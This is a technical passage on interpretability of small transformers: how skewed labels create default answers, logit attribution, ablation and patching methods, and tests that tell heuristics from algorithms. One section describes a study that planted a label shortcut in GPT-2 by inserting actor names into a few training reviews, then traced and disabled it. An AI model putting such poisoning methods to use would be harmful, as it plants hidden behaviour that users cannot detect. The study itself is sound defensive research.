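| 1 and 0 | 0.03% | 0.08% and 0.002% | 16% |

The last column shows that the model would be wrong more often on rare answers even if all the gaps were equal. When the largest digit is small, the list can contain few different digits, so it often has several copies of the digit just below the largest. With every gap at 1 and equally strong copying, the model would be wrong on 0.8% of random lists but 4.2% of a stratified test set. Smaller gaps between small digits would widen this difference.

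The gaps are predicted to be smaller at the low end, but the average gap reported by Gross and colleagues can't confirm this. Their scores rose at every step, and an average of 1.236 is compatible with large steps at the top of the range and small ones at the bottom. Subtracting neighbouring entries in one row of the QK table would show whether the prediction holds for any given trained model.

A training run would have included only about 55 lists with no number above 6, which may be why these models copy small numbers unreliably. But that weakness is in what the head copies, not where it attends.

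### Rare inputs in sorting models

Sorting models provide a closer test of whether attention scores stay poorly trained where examples are rare. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer models to read ten different numbers from 0 to 50 and write them in increasing order. At each step, a head should attend to the smallest number larger than the one just written, so among the larger numbers, the scores should fall as the numbers increase.

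In the main model, two heads divided the numbers between them, each copying only certain ranges. Urdshals and Urdshals used these ranges to split the relevant parts of the QK tables into nine regions, and measured how often each region applied in the training lists. Five regions were common, each covering 3% to 30% of the steps. In all five, the scores fell as they should, and the average loss was below 0.04.

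The other four regions, for large jumps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list, each covered less than 0.5% of the steps. The scores had a normal slope in one region, were almost flat in another and sloped the wrong way in the remaining two, one of which never occurred in the data. In the three regions that did occur, the loss was between 0.30 and 0.62. It was high even where the slope was normal, so poor scores can't be the only cause of the high loss.

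These results support the general mechanism but not the specific prediction about skewed labels. Every number from 0 to 50 is equally likely to be in a list, and each number in a list is the correct answer exactly once, so the labels are balanced. The skew is in the spacing between neighbouring numbers.

Urdshals and Urdshals also varied the average spacing in the training lists about tenfold. Closer spacing led to steeper scores, and the slope multiplied by the average spacing stayed nearly constant. The models seem to have learned scores about as steep as their training lists required. The researchers did not change the slopes directly to test the effect on sorting.

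### Replacing attention with its average

A head's attention pattern can vary across inputs without having much effect on the model's answers. One way to check is to replace each head's attention weights with their averages over the whole dataset and run the model again. If the answers barely change, the variation contributed little to them.

One example comes from a public interpretability challenge, which used a one-layer transformer with an MLP, trained to label pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1. The model labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly, and still labelled 92.7% correctly with attention fixed at its average.

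When attention is fixed, the vector entering the MLP is a constant plus one contribution from each number, which makes the rest of the model much easier to describe. Two directions in that vector carried most of the information, and the model output 1 when the values along both were above a threshold. The MLP mainly combined these two conditions. The researchers concluded that the network had stored the approximate shape of the labelled regions and had not learned the rule behind the labels.

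Attention still affected this model's labels, since holding it fixed raised the number of wrong labels from about 180 to about 930 out of 12,769 pairs. But some of the extra errors may come from the intervention itself. The MLP learned its thresholds while attention was varying, so it may have adjusted to variation that carried no useful information. The errors made with fixed attention lay close to the thresholds, which fits this explanation.

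The same replacement would greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that finds the largest of five digits. Its average attention is 20% on every position, because the largest digit is equally likely to be anywhere. If it copied every digit equally strongly, the model would answer with the digit that appears most often. If it broke ties at random, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 25.3%, well below the 41% for always answering 9. A slight bias towards larger numbers, like the one Gross and colleagues observed outside the attention head in their model, would break ties in favour of the larger digit and raise accuracy to 53.1%. Accuracy after the replacement therefore also depends on what the rest of the model does by default.

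### Where attention weights mislead

A large attention weight shows that a head is reading a token, but the OV circuit determines what the head does with it. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained a model on more closely spaced lists, its two heads had similar attention patterns, but the first copied the numbers it attended to and the second lowered their logits. Replacing the second head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly, so that head was only making small adjustments to the answer. The attention patterns alone would have suggested that both heads did the same thing. Averaging attention over heads, as Chou and Hoang did in their parity models, can hide this kind of difference.

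A head can also look selective on common inputs without being selective in general. For example, if a head in a digit model gives each digit an attention score 1 higher than the digit below it, the head puts 87% of its attention on the 9 in the list 9, 7, 4, 2, 0, so it appears to have learned to find the maximum. In the list 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, it puts 40% on the 9, and the model gives the wrong answer. A handful of random lists would be much more likely to include one like the first than one like the second.

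Longer lists can expose the same weakness. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a single attention head to predict a feature of the largest item in a set. The head attended sharply to the largest item in sets of up to 16 items, the sizes used in training. As the set repeatedly doubled in size, attention spread more evenly across the items.

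If the highest and lowest attention scores in a list of $n$ items differ by at most $\delta$, no item can receive a softmax weight above $e^{\delta}/n$. A trained transformer with a finite vocabulary has a fixed limit on $\delta$, so every weight approaches zero as the list grows. A head that finds the maximum by softmax attention can therefore concentrate its weight on that item only up to some list length, even if it scores the items in the right order.

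### Reading weight tables without the data

Each pair of entries in the QK and OV tables corresponds to a skip-trigram, a rule that links an earlier token and the current token to a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues described one-layer attention-only transformers in terms of these rules. Other researchers objected that the rules do not act separately, because attention weights add up to one, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others.

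A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a model reads A or B, then C or D, then Q. It should answer T after ACQ and BDQ, and F after ADQ and BCQ. If each letter adds a fixed amount to the logit of T minus the logit of F, call the amounts $f(A)$, $f(B)$, $f(C)$ and $f(D)$, and include any constant from Q in the first two. The two T cases require

$$f(A)+f(C)>0\quad\text{and}\quad f(B)+f(D)>0,$$

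so all four amounts must have a positive sum. The two F cases require the same sum to be negative. No set of separate rules can therefore solve the task.

Two attention heads can solve the task. The first attends to B whenever B is present and writes nothing. When B is absent, it attends to C or D, writing T for C and F for D. The second head treats A the way the first treats B, but writes F for C and T for D. In the first head's tables, B has the highest attention score but no effect on any answer by itself. It matters because it competes with C and D for attention when they appear in the same input.

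The digit task depends on the data in the same way. If the digits in a list must all be different, as in Wu's version of the task, no digit can outweigh a larger one by appearing several times. With equally strong copying, any positive gap is then enough, but when digits can repeat, the gap must be above 1.39. A model with a given QK table could therefore always be right on lists of distinct digits but sometimes wrong on lists that allow repeats.

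Researchers who favor reading the weights accept that tokens compete for attention. They compare the scores to the binding strengths of proteins, which are worth knowing even though a strongly binding protein can block a weaker one, so predicting the outcome also requires knowing which proteins are present. They worry more about building an explanation from a narrow set of inputs and finding that it fails on others.

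A natural test set can miss a small gap in a model trained on skewed labels, because it contains few of the lists that would expose the gap. Only one in 20,000 random lists consists of one 1 and four 0s, but the entries for 1 and 0 in the QK and OV tables are enough to predict how the attention head will handle such a list.

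## Which components carry the default answer

The QK and OV tables describe a single attention head, but a default answer can come from any part of the model. To find its source, researchers split each answer's logit into the amount each component adds, then change components one at a time to measure their effects.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

The final vector $h$ at the answer position is the sum of the embeddings, known here as the direct path, and the outputs of the heads, the MLPs and any bias vectors. If nothing comes between $h$ and the unembedding matrix $U$, the logit of answer $j$ is a matching sum:

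$$z_j = z_j^{\text{direct}}+\sum_{\text{heads}}z_j^{\text{head}}+\sum_{\text{MLPs}}z_j^{\text{MLP}}+z_j^{\text{bias}}.$$

This split is called direct logit attribution. Layer normalisation complicates it by dividing $h$ by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of its entries, which depends on all the components together. The usual solution, used for example in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), is to run the model on an input, record $\sigma$ and treat it as a fixed number. Component $c$ then contributes

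$$z_j^{(c)}=\frac{(\gamma\odot\tilde h_c)\,U_j}{\sigma},$$

where $\tilde h_c$ is the component's vector minus the mean of its entries, $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each entry and $U_j$ is the column of $U$ for answer $j$. With $\sigma$ fixed, the contributions add up to the logit again. They don't say exactly what would happen without the component, because removing it would also change $\sigma$.

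Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified version of a task in which the model completes sentences like "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to". The answer is the name that appears only once. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%. With two heads, the model was always right. The first head mostly raised both names' logits together, while the second mostly raised the correct name's logit relative to the other. Attribution based on the correct name's logit alone would attribute much of the result to the first head, although that head does little to separate the two names' logits.

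### The average part and the rest

A component's contribution can be split further, into its average over inputs and whatever remains on a particular input $x$:

$$z_j^{(c)}(x)=\bar z_j^{(c)}+r_j^{(c)}(x).$$

Adding up each component's average contribution to an answer gives the model's constant preference for that answer. This constant can include the label prior, with several components each contributing part of it. The evidence from the input is in how each component's contribution differs from its average.

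While a model predicts only the prior, the constant part of its logits matches the logarithm of the prior, up to an amount shared by all answers. Later in training the two can differ. Suppose answer A is correct 60% of the time and B 40%, and a model always gives the correct answer a probability of 99%. A's logit is then 4.6 higher than B's on 60% of inputs and 4.6 lower on the rest. The average difference is 0.92, more than twice the log prior ratio, $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. Yet the model has no bias towards A, and the average is positive only because A is correct more often.

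Averaging over a stratified test set correctly gives a difference of zero in this example. If a head copies the largest digit, its average output over natural lists will favour 9 partly because those lists often contain a 9. Comparing the natural and stratified averages helps separate this effect from a fixed preference.

### An overridden 6

The following numbers are invented. A model of the five-digit task receives a list whose largest digit is 6 and answers 9. Its constant part equals the log prior, so it favours 9 over 6 by

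$$\ln\frac{0.4095}{0.0903}=1.51.$$

| Part of the logits | Logit of 9 minus logit of 6 |
|---|---|
| Constant part, all components | +1.51 |
| Attention head, input-dependent part | −0.90 |
| MLP, input-dependent part | −0.30 |
| Total | +0.31 |

The head and the MLP both favour the correct answer, 6, but the constant outweighs them by favouring the default answer, 9, by 1.51. Subtracting the log prior from each logit removes this advantage and leaves 6 ahead by 1.20, which shows that the evidence for 6 reached the output.

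Bayes' rule explains why this subtraction is meaningful. If a model's probabilities are accurate given what it has detected in the input, then

$$z_9-z_6=\ln\frac{P(9)}{P(6)}+\ln\frac{P(x\mid 9)}{P(x\mid 6)},$$

where $x$ now stands for what the model has detected. The last term is the evidence. In the example, what the model detected is 3.3 times as likely when the answer is 6 as when it is 9. However, 9 is 4.5 times as common. The evidence is also weak for this task, because a list without a 9 can't have 9 as its answer, and a model that had checked every digit would rule it out.

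If 9 had still had the highest logit after the subtraction, the logits would have lacked enough evidence to favor 6. Earlier layers might still have contained that evidence, since a model can detect something without using it in its answer.

The gcd models should show this second kind of failure. For the pair 21 and 35, the base-10 model can determine only that the gcd isn't divisible by 2 or 5. If we treat each gcd as a single answer, the model's best prediction gives every gcd $k$ in this group a probability of $P(k)/P(c)$, where $P(k)$ is the frequency of $k$ and $P(c)$ is the frequency of the whole group. Subtracting $\ln P(k)$ from the log probability leaves $-\ln P(c)$ for all of them. The default answer, 1, then ties with 3, 7, 9 and the rest of the group, so the subtraction doesn't single out the correct answer, 7.

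The check has to include every possible answer. In the digit task, subtracting the log prior raises the logit of 0 by 10.6 relative to the logit of 9, so a model that hasn't learned how rare 0 is may answer 0 for lists that contain much larger digits. It is safer to subtract the model's own constant part, measured on a stratified set, and check whether the result agrees with subtracting the prior.

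### Removing or replacing a component's output

Attribution measures what a component adds to the logits on a normal run. Finding out what the component causes requires changing it and rerunning the rest of the model.

| Method | What replaces the component's output | What happens to its constant part |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Removed |
| Average ablation | Its average over a set of inputs | Kept |
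| Resampled ablation | Its output on a random input | Kept on average, with evidence from the wrong input |
| Activation patching | Its output on a chosen input | Usually kept, with evidence from the chosen input |

Zero ablation tests how the model performs without a component's output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on the average output as a kind of bias term.

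Average ablation removes the part of a component's output that varies between inputs and keeps the constant part, so it tests whether the model depends on the component's information about a particular input. If a model still answers 9 after average ablation, the ablated component may still be the main source of that default.

Zero ablation and average ablation can give very different results in the invented example. Suppose the head supplies 1.00 of the constant 1.51 in favour of 9. On this list, its total contribution favours 9 by only 0.10, because it also supplies 0.90 of evidence for 6. Zero ablation lowers the lead of 9 from 0.31 to 0.21, which suggests that the head has little effect. Average ablation raises the lead to 1.21, which shows that the head supplied most of the evidence for 6. Both results assume that the MLP's output stays the same, but in a real model it would usually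 change.

The choice of inputs to average over also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over similar sentences with three different names, because every sentence in their task repeats a name and an average over those sentences would have preserved the repetition. In the digit task, averaging over natural lists keeps a head's tendency to favour 9, while averaging over stratified lists removes the part of that tendency that comes only from 9 being a common answer.

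Resampled ablation replaces a component's output with one it produces on another input, whereas an average may be a value the component never produces. But because the labels are skewed, 41% of the replacements in the digit task would come from lists whose answer is 9, so a head that normally copies the maximum would often push the model towards 9. If a component affects the logits only directly, the average loss under resampling is at least as high as under average ablation over the same inputs, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits.

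Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between the damage an ablation does by deleting information and the damage it does by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones. They tested this on the same kind of sentences in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the loss increase was 11% of that under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under average ablation. Most of the damage that the older methods measured in this test was therefore spoofing.

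If one component supplied all the logits, the best constant replacement would reproduce the model's average prediction, which equals the label prior when the model's probabilities are accurate overall. In the example with answers A and B, this replacement would give A a probability of about 60%. Average ablation would give A 71%, because averaging logits differs from averaging probabilities.

Activation patching is a narrower test, since the experimenter chooses the input that supplies the replacement activation. Suppose the model answers 9 for one list with a maximum of 6 but answers correctly for another list with the same maximum. The experimenter can copy the head's output from the second run into the first. A change from 9 to 6 would show that the head's output on the first list was too weak or pointed the wrong way. Wang and colleagues developed a version called path patching, which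 changes only selected routes out of a component. It can separate a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later heads.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in any ablation experiment, including which positions to change and whether to damage a working model or restore a damaged one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, the average is computed separately for each token position. Without these details, it is hard to interpret a statement that a component "matters". Accuracy after an ablation should also be compared with the accuracy of guessing, as with the trapped parity models.

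### A default plus sign with almost no skew

A default answer doesn't always come from skewed labels. In one experiment, a researcher trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction problems such as $16-46=-30$, with both numbers from 0 to 99. After the equals sign, the model had to output a plus or minus sign, then the size of the difference. It predicted 98.5% of the signs correctly.

Most of the information about the sign passed through the MLP. About half of its 512 neurons responded to the difference between the two numbers, $a$ and $b$. One had an input of roughly

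$$-0.024\,(a-b)+0.126.$$

The neuron's input is 1.33 for $20-70$ and −1.07 for $70-20$. These neurons pass on only positive inputs, so the neuron is active in the first case and outputs zero in the second. When $b$ is larger than $a$, neurons of this kind lower the logit of plus and raise the logit of minus. When $a$ is clearly larger, they output zero, and the constant part of the logits favours plus.

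The researcher measured this default by setting the embeddings of both numbers to zero. The logit of plus was then 18.6 and the logit of minus was 6.2, so the model always answered plus. The researcher interpreted this as hedging, because zero counts as positive, which makes plus the correct sign for 50.5% of problems.

The size of the gap makes that explanation unlikely. Of the 10,000 possible problems, 5,050 have a plus sign and 4,950 a minus sign, so the log prior ratio is only 0.02. The measured gap of 12.4 is about 620 times as large. A model that predicted the label frequencies would give the two signs nearly equal probabilities, for a loss of 0.69 nats. With a fixed gap of 12.4, the loss is about 6.1 nats, because the model gives plus almost all the probability on every problem and is wrong on nearly half of them. Subtracting the log prior would not visibly change this default.

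The default more likely arises because there are only two possible answers, so the model needs to detect only one and the constant part can produce the other. It could equally have detected positive results and defaulted to minus. The slight skew may have influenced which sign became the default, but a single trained model can't show this. Training many models from different random weights, and then repeating the experiment with zero counted as negative, would show whether the default follows the more common sign.

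Setting the embeddings to zero is also an unnatural test because no real problem has blank numbers. The gap of 12.4 may therefore not occur on any input the model normally receives. On ordinary problems where $a$ is larger, the gap was about 20, so the numbers seem to add some support for plus.

Another ablation had a similar problem. When the researcher set the outputs of the 270 neurons most sensitive to the difference to zero, sign accuracy fell to 12.7%. A model that always output the same sign would score about 50%. The ablation may have removed so much of the constant support for the sign tokens that the model often output a number instead. Replacing each neuron's output with its average would have kept that support. Setting the other 242 neurons to zero barely changed the results.

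*2 digit subtraction*, a follow-up on the same model, corrects a bug in the earlier calculation of how heads affect the neurons. The logit gap and the neuron ablations don't appear to depend on that calculation. The follow-up also found that, after the model writes the sign, one head attends to the larger number and another to the smaller, depending on the sign. A wrong default sign could therefore also cause errors in the number.

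### A shortcut traced to a few heads

The default plus sign is in the constant part of the logits. A shortcut based on the input should appear in the remainders instead. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced one such shortcut through GPT-2 in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained the model to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, with equal numbers of each. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted the name of an actor who always appeared with the same label.

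This was enough to create a strong shortcut. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they contained the name associated with negative reviews. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they contained the other name.

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find which components carried the shortcut. They replaced activations from reviews containing the shortcut name with activations from the same reviews containing a random name. One head in the last layer had the largest direct effect on the label, followed by two heads in the layer before. The main head attended more to the shortcut name than to random names, and its output favoured the associated label more strongly.

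The MLPs had little direct effect, but the first MLP strongly affected the input to these heads. Copying the activations along this route into reviews with a random name reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy that the shortcut caused on positive reviews, so the rest of the drop must have come through other routes.

Disabling the heads that most strongly affected the label cut the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point, so these heads contributed little to ordinary classification. Subtracting the log prior would not have helped, because the two labels were equally common.

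### Where attribution goes wrong

Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct effect on the logits, assuming that later components don't change its output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear exception in a four-layer language model. Six heads in the third layer removed about 91% of one first-layer head's output. When the researchers blocked that output from reaching the six heads, most of the erasure disappeared.

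Attribution still credited the first head with predictions it hadn't influenced. In a sentence about something on the top or bottom of a cupboard, the head appeared to favour "bottom", but its apparent contribution stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues replaced its input with unrelated text. The same replacement changed the result considerably for four other heads with large contributions.

Splitting each component's contribution into its average and the remainder would have revealed this head, because its contribution barely depended on the input. This case also shows why one large constant isn't enough to identify the source of a default. Other components may supply the opposite constant, so the constants have to be added up first. In a one-layer model without an MLP, no later component can cancel a head's output, but other heads still can.

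Attribution can also miss components that act through others. *reward-lens* (2026) compares attribution with patching in reward models, which score responses instead of predicting tokens. In one model, the attribution and patching rankings of 64 components had an average correlation of −0.03. Late MLPs had the largest direct contributions, while patching had its largest effects in early layers, whose outputs feed into all later layers. The comparison used only one pair of responses per category, but its findings fit the text-classification results, in which the first MLP mattered mainly through later heads.

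Even an exact decomposition may not identify a responsible component. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic trained a one-layer language model with no normalisation or biases, whose logits are exactly the sum of a direct path, an attention path and an MLP path. The model correctly completed "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the highest-scoring token was "Mrs" in the direct path, "ely" in the attention path and "ATION" in the MLP path. "E" scored fairly high in all three and had the highest total. A default answer could also have the highest total without scoring highest in any component.

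Turner and colleagues also found that a constant bias can be hard to detect when its inputs are examined separately. One internal feature received information about position by two routes. Both inputs varied with position, but the variations almost cancelled, leaving a roughly constant bias. Either input alone would suggest that the feature tracked position.

Large weights can be misleading too. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favoured "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues estimate the effect of a weight $w$ on the output as

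$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb E\!\left[s^2p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

where $s$ is the strength of the signal passing through the weight and $p_j$ is the probability of the answer it affects. If $p_j$ is close to zero, even a large weight has little effect. In a digit model that predicts only the prior, $p_j(1-p_j)$ is about 0.24 for the answer 9 and 0.00001 for the answer 0. Equally large weights would therefore have about 24,000 times as much effect through 9 as through 0, so a list of the largest weights could greatly exaggerate the importance of rare answers.

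Some components become important only when others are missing. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that normally copied the correct name in GPT-2 small, backup heads copied it instead. An ablation can therefore underestimate a component's usual role. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies transformers that find formulas to fit data, and ranks components by how much removing each one changes the logits. Restoring components in that order worked only once nearly all of them were back, which is another reason not to judge components one at a time.

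Wang and colleagues also found heads that consistently lowered the correct name's logit, and suggested that these might prevent very high losses when the model is wrong. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) introduces an attribution method that stops at the logits, and acknowledges that the method misses such heads. Such a head could make a default answer win without favouring it. In the digit example, suppose another head had favoured 6 by 0.50 and a suppressing head had cancelled this. Removing the suppressing head would change the answer from 9 to 6, even though the preference for 9 came entirely from the constant part.

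## Tests that tell a heuristic from an algorithm

Attribution and ablation require access to a model's internals. Many heuristics are easier to detect without that access, by testing the model on inputs where the heuristic and the true rule give different answers. The tests below range from the simplest, which need only a list of the model's answers, to proofs based on its weights.

Three simple rules for the largest of five digits show what each test can detect:

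- The 9-or-8 rule answers 9 if the list contains a 9, and otherwise answers 8.
- The first-four rule gives the largest of the first four digits and ignores the last one.
- The true maximum compares all five digits.

| Test lists | 9-or-8 rule | First-four rule | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 lists (natural) | 67.2% | 84.7% | 100% |
| Every answer equally common (stratified) | 20% | 89.2% | 100% |
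| Largest digit is 7 or less | 0% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Only copy of the largest digit is last | 69.5% | 0% | 100% |

Each heuristic fails completely on one kind of list but does slightly better than usual on the kind that defeats the other.

### Scores and error tables

The simplest check is to compare a model's accuracy with that of the best constant guess, which scores 41.0% on this task. Charton's base-31 gcd model barely passes the equivalent check, but both heuristics here pass easily. Beating a constant guess shows only that a model uses some of its input, possibly very little. For example, a rule that uses only the last digit, repeating a 9, 8 or 7 and otherwise answering 9, scores 44.7%. With 1,000 test lists, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so clearly separating this rule from a constant guess takes several thousand lists.

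A table of the model's answers for each correct answer takes no extra work and is much more informative. The 9-or-8 rule outputs only those two digits, and its errors are all too large because it outputs 8 when the largest digit is 7 or less. The first-four rule's errors are all too small. When the largest digit is 9, it outputs 9 in 84.0% of cases, 8 in 6.0% and 7 in 4.1%, with the rest spread over smaller digits. The first pattern suggests that the model has a default answer, and the second that it ignores part of the list.

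Random lists leave some rows of this table almost empty. Only about three in 10,000 have 1 as their largest digit. A stratified test set fills these rows. To make a list whose largest digit is $m$, one can draw five digits from 0 to $m$ and keep the list only if it contains an $m$.

The 9-or-8 rule does badly on the stratified set because it can get only two of the ten answers right. But the first-four rule scores higher there than on natural lists, because a list whose largest digit is small is more likely to contain several copies of that digit, so ignoring the last digit matters less. The rule is wrong on 16.0% of lists whose largest digit is 9, but on only 3.2% of those whose largest digit is 1. Stratifying balances the answers but doesn't change the digits' positions, so it can't reveal a weakness that depends on position.

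The average stratified score can also exaggerate a tiny fault. Only the all-zero list has 0 as its largest digit, so a model that gets only that list wrong scores 90% on the stratified set and 99.999% on natural lists. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem. If some scores are low, subtracting the log prior from the logits can help show whether the model lacks evidence for those answers or a default outweighs the evidence it has.

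Researchers can also stratify by a property of the input, such as its length. In an early example, *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained a T5 language model with 220 million parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to 60 digits. When they drew the numbers uniformly, about 90% had the full 60 digits. The model scored 100% on new pairs drawn the same way, but only 1.4% on a test set in which all lengths from 2 to 60 digits were equally common. A model trained on equally common lengths scored 100% on both test sets. The skew here was in input length rather than in the labels, since few sums occur more than once.

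### Contradiction sets

If the error table suggests that a model ignores the last digit, the next step is to build a contradiction set of the 15,333 lists whose largest digit appears only once, in the last position. The first-four rule gets every one of these lists wrong.

A score of zero is stronger evidence of a heuristic than a low score is. Random guessing would get 10% of these lists right, and always answering 9 would get 42.8%. To be wrong every time, a model has to follow something that reliably leads to wrong answers, as Chou and Hoang's trapped parity models did.

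Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. In a task with two answers, a score near 50% could come from guessing, or from following the shortcut half the time and the true rule the other half. The agreement set separates these cases, because only the model that mixes the shortcut and the rule scores 100% there. With ten possible answers, the errors are also informative. If nearly every wrong answer equals the largest of the first four digits, the model is probably using the suspected shortcut.

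A contradiction set tests only the shortcut it was built for. For example, the 9-or-8 rule scores 69.5% on lists with the largest digit last and 67.2% on natural lists. A model can therefore pass one contradiction test while relying entirely on a different shortcut.

### Changes that should or should not matter

One can test a model without guessing which shortcut it uses by changing an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer. If the task is to find the largest digit in a list, changing one digit to 9 must make the answer 9, swapping two digits must leave the answer unchanged, and adding 1 to every digit of a list without a 9 must raise the answer by 1.

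The table gives the percentage of lists on which each rule responds correctly to such changes. It includes another wrong rule, which outputs the second-largest digit (counting repeats).

| Change | Required effect | 9-or-8 rule | First-four rule | Second-largest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the last digit 9, if the list has no 9 | Answer becomes 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Swap the first and last digits | No change | 100% | 69.3% | 100% |
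| Add 1 to every digit, if the list has no 9 | Answer rises by 1 | 44.5% | 100% | 100% |

The swap catches the first-four rule twice as often as an ordinary accuracy test does. The swap changes the rule's answer on 30.7% of random lists, while the rule is wrong on 15.3%. A change means the rule was wrong either before or after the swap. It can't be wrong both times, because the only copy of the largest digit can't be last in both versions.

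Another advantage of swapping and adding 1 is that the experimenter only needs to know how the correct answer should change, not what it is. But because consistency tests like these don't check the answer itself, they can rule out many heuristics but can't confirm that a model is computing the right function. For example, the second-largest rule passes both tests on every list, yet it gives the largest digit only when there is a tie for first place, which happens 23.3% of the time.

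Researchers have applied similar tests to language models. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model that adds should be equally accurate when the two numbers are swapped. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) compares how Google's gemma-2-2b handles 64 kinds of addition problem, each defined by the lengths of the two numbers. The model's accuracy differed considerably depending on whether the longer number came first, and so did the components it used.

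A more drastic change is to replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites experiments in which Yan and colleagues permuted the digits or replaced them this way, and language models failed systematically. This test would be unfair for a small transformer trained from scratch on ten digit tokens, because the embedding of an eleventh token would still have its random starting values and would contain no information about the token's meaning.

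### Beyond the training range

An algorithm for addition works on numbers of any length, so one could test whether a model has learned one by giving it longer numbers than it saw in training. But longer numbers also require the model to keep track of more places, which makes the results harder to interpret.

Nogueira and colleagues made addition easier for T5 models by writing the place value after every digit, so that 832 became a compact form of "8 hundreds, 3 tens, 2 units". They trained models of four sizes on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested them on 60-digit numbers. Accuracy was 0.4%, 86.2%, 44.2% and 98.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. When the training data included numbers of up to 60 digits, all four scored at least 99.8%. Results varied widely between runs, and models trained on up to 15 digits scored zero on 20-digit numbers.

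Such a score can be misleading. One model trained on sums of up to 30 digits labelled the first 23 places of a 60-digit sum correctly, skipped the next ten, then labelled every remaining place down to the units. The skip made its answer wrong whether or not it could add two digits and a carry.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) separated these skills a little further. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model, on additions of up to 20 digits. It scored 76.1% within that range and zero at 21 to 24 digits. They then gave the model a marker for each digit's column, which helps it line up the digits but contains no information about how to add or carry. Accuracy rose to 91.8% within the training range, 72.9% at 21 and 22 digits, and 34.2% at 23 and 24. Part of the original failure therefore came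 from how the model represented positions.

In another of their experiments, better number representations weren't enough to make a model add longer numbers reliably. A simple classifier could read the last digit of the sum from the internal state of a fine-tuned Llama model only 12.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Extra numerical training raised this to 84.8%, but the model's accuracy on numbers three or four digits beyond the training range was still only 0.1%. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't fully separate the problem of representing long numbers from that of applying the addition procedure to them.

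The digit task has the same complication. A model trained on five positions has no trained position vector for a sixth, so a failure on six-digit lists is weak evidence of how it compares digits. Testing unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts is more informative. For example, a model could be trained on lists that never contain both a 3 and a 7, then tested on lists that do. The models of Ye and colleagues failed a test of this kind on networks of two ten-node chains. These networks had the same 20 nodes as the training networks, so a problem with encoding larger inputs can't explain the failure.

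Test inputs can also differ from the training distribution in ways other than size. Some recurrent networks can solve mazes larger than those in their training data, which led researchers to suggest that the networks had learned a general maze-solving algorithm. When another group varied other properties of the mazes, the networks failed in several ways.

### Using the weights to choose test inputs

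Random inputs rarely expose an unusual weakness, and there are too many possible contradiction sets to try them all. Reading a model's weights can suggest what to test. In one experiment, a researcher trained small attention-only transformers to predict 24-letter sequences, each consisting of a random block of six letters that appears four times in a row. An ideal model would guess the first block and copy it from then on.

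Two of the models had similar losses on random test sequences. A one-layer model modified to mix the previous letter into each attention key had a loss of 1.24, and an ordinary two-layer model had a loss of 1.40.

The researcher examined the direct path, using the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix that links each current letter to each possible next letter:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

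This measure is close to 1 if the path copies the current letter and close to −1 if it suppresses it. It was close to −1 in both models. Suppressing the current letter usually helps, because in a random block the next letter is the same only once in 26 times. But the rule should fail on a valid input such as AABBCC repeated four times. On sequences of doubled letters, the loss rose to 2.31 in both models. Only one random block in 17,576 consists of three doubled letters, so the test loss barely reflected this weakness.

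Judging from the attention heads, the one-layer model seemed to copy from the most recent block, while the two-layer model seemed to look for the first occurrence of a letter. Every block in a training sequence is the same, so both methods copy the same letters. The researcher therefore ran another test, giving the models two different blocks, XYZRST and ABCDEF, and measuring the loss on two possible continuations.

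| Continuation after XYZRSTABCDEF | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRST repeated | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEF repeated | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The two-layer model gave a high probability to the first block returning. Its loss on the other continuation was 6.42, about twice the loss from giving all 26 letters equal probability. The one-layer model gave the second block a slightly higher probability than the first. Both results matched the predictions from the weights, although the researcher was less confident about the explanation of the two-layer model.

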